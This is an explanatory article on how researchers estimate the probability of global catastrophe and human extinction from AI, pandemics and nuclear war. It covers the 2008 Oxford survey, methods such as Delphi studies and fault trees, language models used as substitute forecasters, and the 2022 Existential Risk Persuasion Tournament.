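# Expert probabilities of global catastrophe from AI, biological and nuclear risks

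## What experts are asked to estimate, and the 2008 Oxford survey

Researchers who study the worst risks facing humanity often ask specialists how likely it is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a pandemic or a nuclear war will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, before 2100. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state such beliefs as probabilities. In an early survey covering many risks at once, held at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, the median answer (half the respondents went higher, half lower) was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a far more elaborate exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

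### Why anyone asks

To estimate the chance of a house fire, an insurer starts with the base rate, which is how often such fires have happened in the past. Human extinction has no base rate. Other species have died out, but ÓhÉigeartaigh argues in the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* that humans differ too much from them for those cases to help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so the chance that one of these will wipe us out in the next hundred years is probably small. We have no such record with engineered viruses or advanced AI.

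Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, argue that anyone who ranks or compares risks has to quantify them. Their examples include the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Its economists had to decide how much to discount benefits to people in the far future. One reason to discount them is that those people may never exist, so the economists used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year. This was more a modelling assumption than a forecast, but a model that leaves out extinction implicitly assumes that its probability is zero.

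Bostrom treats a probability of this kind, which cannot be a frequency, as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. In his example, a cave is empty, but if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters to your decision.

### Catastrophe, extinction, existential catastrophe

Studies in this field measure different outcomes, and their numbers are comparable only where the outcomes match. In the 2022 tournament, a *catastrophe* meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage, proposed by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

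The 2022 organisers defined *extinction* as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, but the 2008 survey had no such threshold.

Bostrom defines an *existential catastrophe* as the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He distinguishes four classes. Humanity may die out before it reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. It may survive but never reach maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover. It may reach maturity in an irremediably flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. An everlasting global tyranny could therefore qualify even if it killed no one, while a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation later recovered.

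### From a century to a year

Time spans differ between studies too. If the risk is the same every year, a yearly probability *r* adds up over *n* years to

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and in reverse, r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

The Oxford survey's 19% covers the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, which corresponds to about 0.23% a year. Dividing 19% by 92 gives 0.21%, which is slightly too low because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it. The Stern Review's 0.1% a year comes to 9.5% over a century. Over 92 years it comes to 8.8%, a little under half the Oxford figure.

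The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. Someone who expects the danger to come from future technology might put the risk at zero before 2050 and about 0.42% a year after that, which also gives 19% by 2100. Readers can't tell these two views apart from the figure for the century alone, although the views have quite different implications for what to do in the next decade.

### Why nobody can mark the answers

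Weather forecasters get feedback every day. The standard way to grade them is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it did not happen and 0.64 if it did.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*. The expected score is

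q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and this is smallest when p = q. With a true belief of 20%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.16, while a report of 0% has one of 0.20. Not every plausible formula has this property. If the penalty were the simple distance between *p* and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.32 from honesty and 0.20 from reporting zero, and would do best to hide the risk entirely.

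The formula needs an outcome, so it can't score a forecast of whether something will happen by 2100 until it happens or 2100 arrives. If human extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. One question in the Oxford survey may already be settled. Respondents gave a median 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people. COVID-19 has since killed several million, so if the virus had a natural origin, that forecast scores 0.16.

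Even in 2100, a single outcome would be weak evidence of who had forecast well. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 1% will score better than one who said 19%, but a true 19% risk fails to materialise about four times in five. Separating good from bad judgement takes many comparable questions, and smaller probabilities require more of them. In a 2013 passage quoted in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock wrote that nobody had yet designed a tournament that could test probabilities of 1% and far below, and that running one might take centuries or millennia.

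### The Oxford conference and its questionnaire

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that Bostrom directed, held its conference on global catastrophic risks at the Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page describes a meeting of scholars from many disciplines, with topics ranging from nuclear terrorism and supernovae to the insurance industry. Several speakers had written chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which came out that month. The journalist Ronald Bailey reported in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* that Bostrom told a small audience at the opening the good news that no existential catastrophe had happened yet.

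The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) cover some twenty lectures. One dealt with the dangers of AI and one with molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of products and weapons atom by atom. Several covered asteroids, comets and exploding stars. Another, by the sociologist James Hughes, dealt with the biases typical of people who think about the end of the world, including excessive optimism, excessive pessimism and fatalism.

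During the meeting the organisers passed round a questionnaire, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page calls informal. It asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, a report of a few pages, published these medians:

| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
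|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
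| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% |

A billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008, so the middle column sets a somewhat higher threshold than the 10% used in 2022, but it has no five-year limit.

The ranking of risks changes from column to column. A natural pandemic is the second most likely to kill a million people but among the least likely to cause extinction. The two most likely causes of extinction are technologies that did not exist in 2008. Half of the eight extinction medians are 1% or lower, which is within the range that Taleb and Tetlock considered untestable.

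Respondents could add their own risks. Several wrote in totalitarian world government, disasters brought on by climate change, ecological or resource crises, and "other risks", whether specified or unknowable. Asteroid impacts, genocide and physics experiments also came up. Asked for policy recommendations, several respondents argued for nuclear disarmament or at least smaller arsenals, and respondents showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted no funding at all, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed these technologies first.

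### Does the table add up?

The eight extinction medians sum to about 17.6%, close to the 19% total. But the war line already contains nuclear war. Without the separate nuclear line the sum is 16.6%, which is the right way to combine the risks if each extinction has exactly one cause. If the risks are instead independent, so that more than one could strike, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 15.6%.

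There may be more double counting than this. The median extinction risk is 4% for all wars and 1% for nuclear wars, so most of the war risk must come from other weapons. The obvious candidates are engineered germs and nanotech weapons, which the survey lists separately. Keeping the nuclear war estimate and dropping the one for all wars lowers the combined figure to 12.9%. Oddly, the median is also higher for nanotech weapons (5%) than for all wars together. Respondents could have supposed that terrorists or lone individuals would use such weapons outside any war, but the simpler explanation is that they filled in each line without checking it against the others.

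The remaining gap to 19% is then between two and six percentage points. Part of it presumably comes from risks missing from the list. Climate change and asteroids were covered in lectures at the conference but not listed in the table, and some respondents will have allowed for unknown risks. If the listed risks are independent, a risk of about 4% from other causes would close the gap.

That calculation wrongly treats the column as one person's opinion. Medians need not add up even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose there are three people and three risks, and each person assigns 10% to a different risk and nothing to the other two. The median for every risk is 0%, but the median total is 10%. Now suppose each person assigns 10% to two risks and nothing to the third, and each leaves out a different risk. The median for every risk is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%, but each person's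 total is 20%. Some or all of the gap in the Oxford table could arise this way, and we would need each respondent's answers to find out.

For engineered pandemics, the median estimate for extinction is a fifth of the median for a billion deaths. For nuclear war it is a tenth, and for natural pandemics a hundredth. For AI both medians are 5%, which may mean respondents thought a superintelligent system that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described the danger this way at the conference. In Reason's *The End of Humanity*, Bailey reports him claiming that there would be no final battle and nowhere to hide, and that failure "kills you immediately". Bailey also reports that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism conceded that neither would end the species.

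I would not lean hard on the equality, though.

Respondents tend to pick round numbers, which may partly explain why both medians were 5%. Individual respondents may still have given the two risks different probabilities. The question covered only superintelligent AI, so it excluded accidents with weaker systems. The organisers also did not ask how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100. A respondent who thought it certain to arrive and 5% likely to kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who thought it 10% likely to arrive and, if it did, 50% likely to kill everyone.

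### What Sandberg and Bostrom warned about

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results with a grain of salt. Their first reason was that they left blank answers out of the medians, although some blanks may have meant zero. If three people answer 1%, 5% and 10% and two leave the line blank, the median is 5%, but it drops to 1% if the blanks count as zeros. Sceptics about nanotechnology or AI may well have skipped those lines, in which case the medians at the top of the table are too high. Blanks also mean that different lines may reflect different groups of people, which is another reason the lines need not add up.

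They also named two biases without explaining them. *Unpacking bias* is the tendency to give a category more probability once its parts are spelled out. People asked about "extinction from any cause" may think of only one or two causes, but if shown eight, they assign some probability to each. This usually makes the parts sum to more than the whole. In the Oxford medians, the parts sum to less than the whole, but the bias could still be present, because respondents who had just considered eight causes may have raised their total as well.

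The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging an event likely when examples come to mind easily. The participants were hearing vivid examples over four days, such as arms control specialist Joseph Cirincione's account of how Russian officers mistook a Norwegian rocket for an American attack in 1995. The heuristic can also make an unprecedented disaster seem unlikely, since there are no examples to remember. Sandberg and Bostrom added "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism" to these two biases, and did not estimate the size or direction of any of them.

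Their list leaves out selection bias. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophe probably think one more likely than their colleagues who stay at home. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many participants received the form or what share returned it, and they do not break the answers down by expertise. An appendix shows the spread of individual answers, but it gives an astronomer's guess about AI the same weight as a computer scientist's. The 19% is the median guess of an unspecified mix of people, few of whom could have been specialists in more than one or two of the eight risks. Beard and colleagues add that answers collected at a conference are hard to keep independent of one another.

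Writers have still cited the survey's 19% figure years later. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* traces it to a 2018 Vox article that gave the chance of human extinction this century as "5 to 19 percent". The post's author had relied on the survey for a personal estimate of 10% and admitted that the support was weak. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds the 19% similar to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century, while stressing that both are subjective. Ord's estimate also covers existential catastrophe, whereas the survey's covers extinction alone.

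On 21 July, the day after the conference closed, many of the participants met again in Oxford for a workshop with policymakers, where they discussed better methods for assessing global catastrophic risks. According to *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008), the workshop advised governments to use prediction markets, expert review and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. It also advised them to watch for ways that cognitive biases and institutional agendas might skew the results.

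## Methods for estimating catastrophes that have never happened

The workshop that followed the Oxford conference recommended the Delphi method in 2008. When Beard and colleagues reviewed the field for the journal *Futures* in 2020, they knew of no Delphi study that had quantified existential risk. They had collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They define "existential risk" more broadly than Bostrom does, to include extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with these.

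### Ten methods, four criteria

Beard and colleagues rated each method from Very Low to High on four criteria. *Rigour* is how well the method uses the little evidence there is. *Uncertainty* is whether it lets people quantify their doubts and helps them correct for bias. *Accessibility* is whether a small research group has the money and skills to use it. *Utility* is whether the results are credible and help with policy. An asterisk marks a rating they were less sure of.

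| Method | Where the number comes from | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | General premises, such as our place in human history | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Past frequencies, or a few simple steps multiplied together | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | A disaster traced back through its possible causes | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
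| Bayesian networks | A similar diagram in which causes can influence one another | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | Existing models of climate, epidemics or asteroid orbits | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | The median or mean of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
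| Weighted aggregation | Many judgements, with more weight for better judges | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Experts who receive training, close questioning or a chance to revise | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | The prices at which people trade bets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

These ratings are informal and have changed. Rowe and Beard (2018) rated individual opinion High for handling uncertainty in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, the working paper behind the review. Its rating in the review two years later was Very Low, probably because the earlier criterion also credited methods that produce a usable figure when little is known, and guessing always produces one.

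### One expert's judgement

In the simplest method, an expert considers the evidence and estimates a probability. The astronomer Martin Rees did this in 2003, when he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century.

One more careful method is to divide the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimate how likely each is to occur and how likely it would then be to kill everyone. The assessor multiplies the two figures for each threat and adds up the results. Suppose one threat has a 10% chance of occurring and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does, and another has a 2% chance of occurring and a 50% chance of killing everyone. The first adds 0.5 percentage points and the second adds 1, for a total risk of 1.5%. A reader who disagrees with one of the four inputs can replace it and keep the rest. This takes almost no effort, yet Beard and colleagues found no good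 example of it in the literature on existential risk. They also note that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few assessors mention having had any.

A published figure may not be its author's best estimate. According to Rowe and Beard, Nicholas Stern picked his extinction probability to justify the highest discount rate he thought defensible. They also report that Martin Hellman, an analyst of nuclear deterrence, understated the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take the estimate seriously. Such numbers can be useful in their original setting, but copying them into a table of forecasts misuses them.

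### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation also relies on opinion, but the organisers take some control over how experts form it. They can start by training the experts in probabilistic reasoning. In one experiment that Beard and colleagues cite, an hour of such training noticeably improved forecasts.

Interviewers can also press experts during the questioning. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, and they disputed whether it could happen at all. He pointed to other natural catastrophes and asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different. He then had the specialists work out what properties such a disease would need. They ended in reasonable agreement, though one still thought it impossible and could now say why: public health authorities would always stop it in time. A questionnaire would have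 missed this reasoning. But pressing experts can also steer their answers, since those who keep hearing that zero is wrong may offer a small number just to move on.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does its work after the first answers are in:

1. Each expert answers the questions separately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons.
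3. Experts with extreme answers have to defend them.
4. Everyone may revise, and the cycle repeats at least once.

Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to a famous colleague. Agreement at the end is still weak evidence of accuracy, because an outlier may give in to avoid the work of writing a defence. In a variant called the IDEA protocol, experts argue openly and then submit their final estimates in private, without aiming for consensus. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a newer, related procedure.

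Some expert panels never agree. Rowe and Beard describe a Delphi study of hepatitis C in which the experts remained too divided for the organisers to establish precise probabilities. That may count as a failure in public health, but Rowe and Beard think an honest display of disagreement is worth having in the field of existential risk, because people there tend to overstate their confidence.

### Fault trees

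Engineers developed fault trees to analyse system failures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace their first large-scale use to an American study of reactor safety in 1975. The analyst writes the disaster at the top, then the events that could bring it about, then the causes of those events. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. For two independent causes,

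AND: P = p₁ × p₂

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Hellman's 2008 estimate of the risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 ends in full-scale nuclear war shows how the multiplication works. It follows a single chain with no OR gates, so Beard and colleagues class it as a toy model, but a branch of a fault tree works the same way. Rowe and Beard set out the steps:

- Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year.
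- One of the three became a crisis, so the chance at this step is 1/3.
- The chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is 0.1 to 0.5.
- The chance that this use leads to full-scale war is 0.1 to 0.5.

The lowest and highest results are

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. If the rate stays constant, that comes to between 2% and 39% over a century.

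The first two steps appear to be based on data, while the last two are based on opinion. Hellman took the third from people involved in the Cuban crisis, whose estimates started at 0.01. He raised the lower end to 0.1 because they had given those estimates before the West knew about Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons, and this decision makes the bottom of the final range ten times higher. The fourth comes from the personal estimates of President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The 25-fold spread in the result therefore comes entirely from subjective judgement.

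Rowe and Beard criticise Hellman for leaving out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, apparently to avoid sounding alarmist. Counting both as triggers that did not escalate would raise the first factor to 0.1 and lower the second to 1/5, so their product would still be 0.02. The product would change only if at least one of them was as grave as the Cuban missile crisis.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for a war between the United States and Russia that begins with a false warning of attack. They used Hellman's crisis rate as an input, with 0.02 a year as the most likely value and a range from 0 to 0.06. Their 90% interval for the yearly probability of such a war runs from 0.001% to 7%. Rowe and Beard conclude that a risk that could be as high as 7% a year deserves more attention than one known to be small, but policymakers may ignore so wide a range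 because they take it as a sign that nobody knows anything.

Fault trees handle connected causes badly. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, but if they always fail together, both fail 10% of the time. Hellman's chain avoids this problem because each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. The problem is harder to avoid in larger models. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current models of AI risk treat all their quantities as independent, even though an AI system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the others.

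Estimates with the same structure can still differ widely. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic, and Ron Fouchier then revised their estimate. Both calculations multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby used historical infection records and got between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year. Fouchier reduced both inputs to allow for modern safety measures and got at most about three in a trillion per worker-year. The slight difference in units explains little of this gap of more than seven orders of magnitude.

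### Weak estimates stay in circulation

Beard and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. They are more concerned that researchers keep citing poorly executed estimates when better ones exist. They attribute much of the poor practice to concern for reputation, since an author who admits uncertainty seems less credible and one who explains the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

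They class the 2008 Oxford survey as a simple opinion survey, and write that many such surveys take little care over the diversity of participants, the statistics or the uncertainty. They repeat Sandberg and Bostrom's own warnings and add one about multiplying medians. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%, 50% and 10%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% risk. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

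Rowe and Beard accept such surveys as a first step where information is scarce, but later authors treat them as more than that. A 2015 report by the Global Challenges Foundation used the Oxford survey as its only source for the probability of unknown risks. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, an online collection, the compiler recalls seeing the 2008 figures many times but never seeing most of the estimates in the review's appendix.

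### Probability and severity

Seth Baum, one of the three authors of the nuclear fault tree, is executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). He praised the review and answered it in the same journal. In the reply, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum splits the probability in two:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂.

P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. P₂ is the probability that the event, if it happens, causes enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe. Estimating P₂ requires a probability distribution over how much harm the event might cause, which depends on how well the survivors cope. Hellman's calculation estimates only P₁.

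Beard and colleagues set severity aside and warned readers that they had. The 2015 Global Challenges report shows how much severity can matter. It gave a 5% chance of a nuclear war within 100 years that could trigger the collapse of civilisation, and a 0.005% chance, a thousand times lower, of one that actually ends in permanent collapse or the death of everyone.

Baum also found that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results, so better analysis generally requires more resources. He doubts that the extra resources are always worthwhile, because some decisions do not depend on the probability. He wants analysts to start from a decision that someone actually faces.

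Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agreed with most of this and added that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can be normative as well as descriptive. Whether a stable tyranny has destroyed humanity's potential, for example, depends partly on one's values, unlike the factual question of whether the population has fallen below some number. They accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. That seems right at least for individual opinion, where writing down the steps makes an estimate more rigorous and may make it easier to produce. They also argued that the appropriate kind of claim depends partly on its purpose.

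### A Delphi study of AI risks

The review had named AI as a prime candidate for structured elicitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous AI capabilities. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

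The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. They gave dangerous capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%, and every risk stayed at 5% or more.

The Delphi study had a low threshold for catastrophic harm: more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. COVID-19 would have met it. The organisers raised the financial limit from 10 billion dollars after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The 2022 tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, and its forecasts for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. An expert in the Delphi study could therefore give a risk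 a 20% probability mainly because of financial damage, while considering extinction out of the question.

The 18 figures alone do not determine the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each were 10% and all were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest figure, about 21%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. The Delphi rounds also do not correct for two possible biases that they acknowledge. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and experts may worry most about their own specialities.

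### When averaging fails

Experts' errors may not cancel out, even though that is the usual reason for asking many of them. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examined a large set of past expert forecasts and found that the errors of point forecasts (single best guesses at a quantity) appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve. In simulations with such distributions, the average may never settle because new extreme values keep shifting it. Adding experts then makes the result worse, because it increases the chance of an extreme answer.

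This mechanism does not distort the median probabilities in the Oxford survey. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so no single answer can move even their average very far, and outliers barely affect the median. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance has also stated a complete distribution, with 5% on extinction and 95% on no extinction. Cooke recommends combining distributions, and finds that larger and more diverse panels help when experts provide distributions. The Delphi study's format, which spreads 100 points over five levels of harm, is consistent with that advice.

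The warning does apply to guesses at a death toll or at the number of years until some technology arrives. Cooke extends it to any way of weighting and combining such guesses, so taking a median may not avoid the problem. It would also apply to averaging odds in the form "one in N". Averaging one in ten and one in a billion this way gives roughly one in 500 million, whereas the average of the two probabilities is 5%.

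A stable median can still be wrong. Surveying more people makes the median a more precise estimate of the group's typical opinion, but it doesn't remove any bias the group shares.

### Language models as substitute experts

Experts are expensive, and few know both AI and a field such as virology. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 specialists, where participants discussed whether large language models could substitute for human experts. Researchers have already tried this in models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which require dozens of probabilities for individual steps. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the simulated experts' risk estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known baselines.

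High correlation with human estimates does not make a model accurate. A model that doubled every human estimate would correlate perfectly with those estimates, but it would be wrong if they were right. Jackson and colleagues consider calibration against real outcomes an unsolved problem, and they think it is circular to use AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems. Policymakers may also distrust the estimates even when they are accurate. If researchers use language models, Jackson and colleagues want them to follow a structured process such as Delphi, with human oversight.

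Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers' median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

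The models' agreement adds little evidence about the risk itself. They learn from overlapping text, which probably includes published surveys on this very question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of *n* answers is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ here, but if it were 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent respondents. Even that covers only random error and leaves any shared bias untouched.

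The typical estimate rose with the price of the model, from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk considers whether their higher estimates might reflect information about their own abilities, but concludes that the data cannot show this. One test would be to train models without any published estimates of the risk and see whether they still estimate 10%.

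## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, run by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) online from June to October 2022. The tournament put two kinds of forecaster on the same teams, let them argue, and paid for arguments that teammates found useful. Experts in a Delphi study also read one another's reasons, but they are not rewarded for persuading anyone.

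One group consisted of superforecasters, who had stood out in Tetlock's earlier tournaments for accurately forecasting events up to two years ahead, such as who would win a foreign election. The other consisted of experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. About 500 people applied to take part. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

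The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a post that Williams wrote with the institute reverses those numbers. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

### Four stages

Every participant had to estimate how likely AI, nuclear war and other hazards were to cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says the definitions alone took about six months, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

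The tournament then went as follows:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, with experts from all fields together, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

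Participants gave reasons at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all. The first-stage forecasts were private but still exposed to outside influence, because the briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The organisers could still use a proper scoring rule for the short-run questions, and they set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. But a few dollars for being right about 2100 would not motivate anyone. The organisers also gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

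The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, which pays forecasters for predicting what another group will forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent teams. A forecast earns a larger prize the closer it is to the other team's median, measured by squared distance.

They use a small game to argue that this produces honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who deviates loses the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, zero and 100 million can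 no longer win, so the other two have to do it as well.

A forecaster might still leave out an obscure fact that the other team is unlikely to know, but large teams reduce this temptation. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In one experiment, 1,500 members of the public answered short-run forecasting questions. One third received no reward for accuracy, one third earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and one third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. So rewarding people for predicting good forecasters' answers can work about as well as rewarding them for predicting the event, at least on questions where those forecasters are known to be good. The experiment can't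 show that the same holds for questions about the year 2100.

The game also assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer, which is a poor description of the debate about AI. An expert who puts the risk at 20%, and knows that superforecasters are sceptical, earns the most by predicting a number well under 1%, so the prize rewards that expert for knowing what superforecasters think.

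The organisers partly avoided this problem by asking each participant for three numbers on every long-run question: their own belief, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. They paid only for the two predictions, but the published medians come mainly from participants' own beliefs.

### The medians

These are the final medians for 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute and Karger's interview. The experts in the rows for all causes come from every field, while those in the rows for AI and nuclear war specialize in that risk.

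| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median for extinction, 5%, fell between the two groups.

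The institute's summary describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but for extinction the ratio between the groups' estimates is almost the same for both risks. Karger thinks the choice between the two measures depends on the purpose. Ratios should be used to calculate expected loss (probability times harm), because a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in the result. Someone who wants to bring a risk below 5% needs to know whether it is already below 5%.

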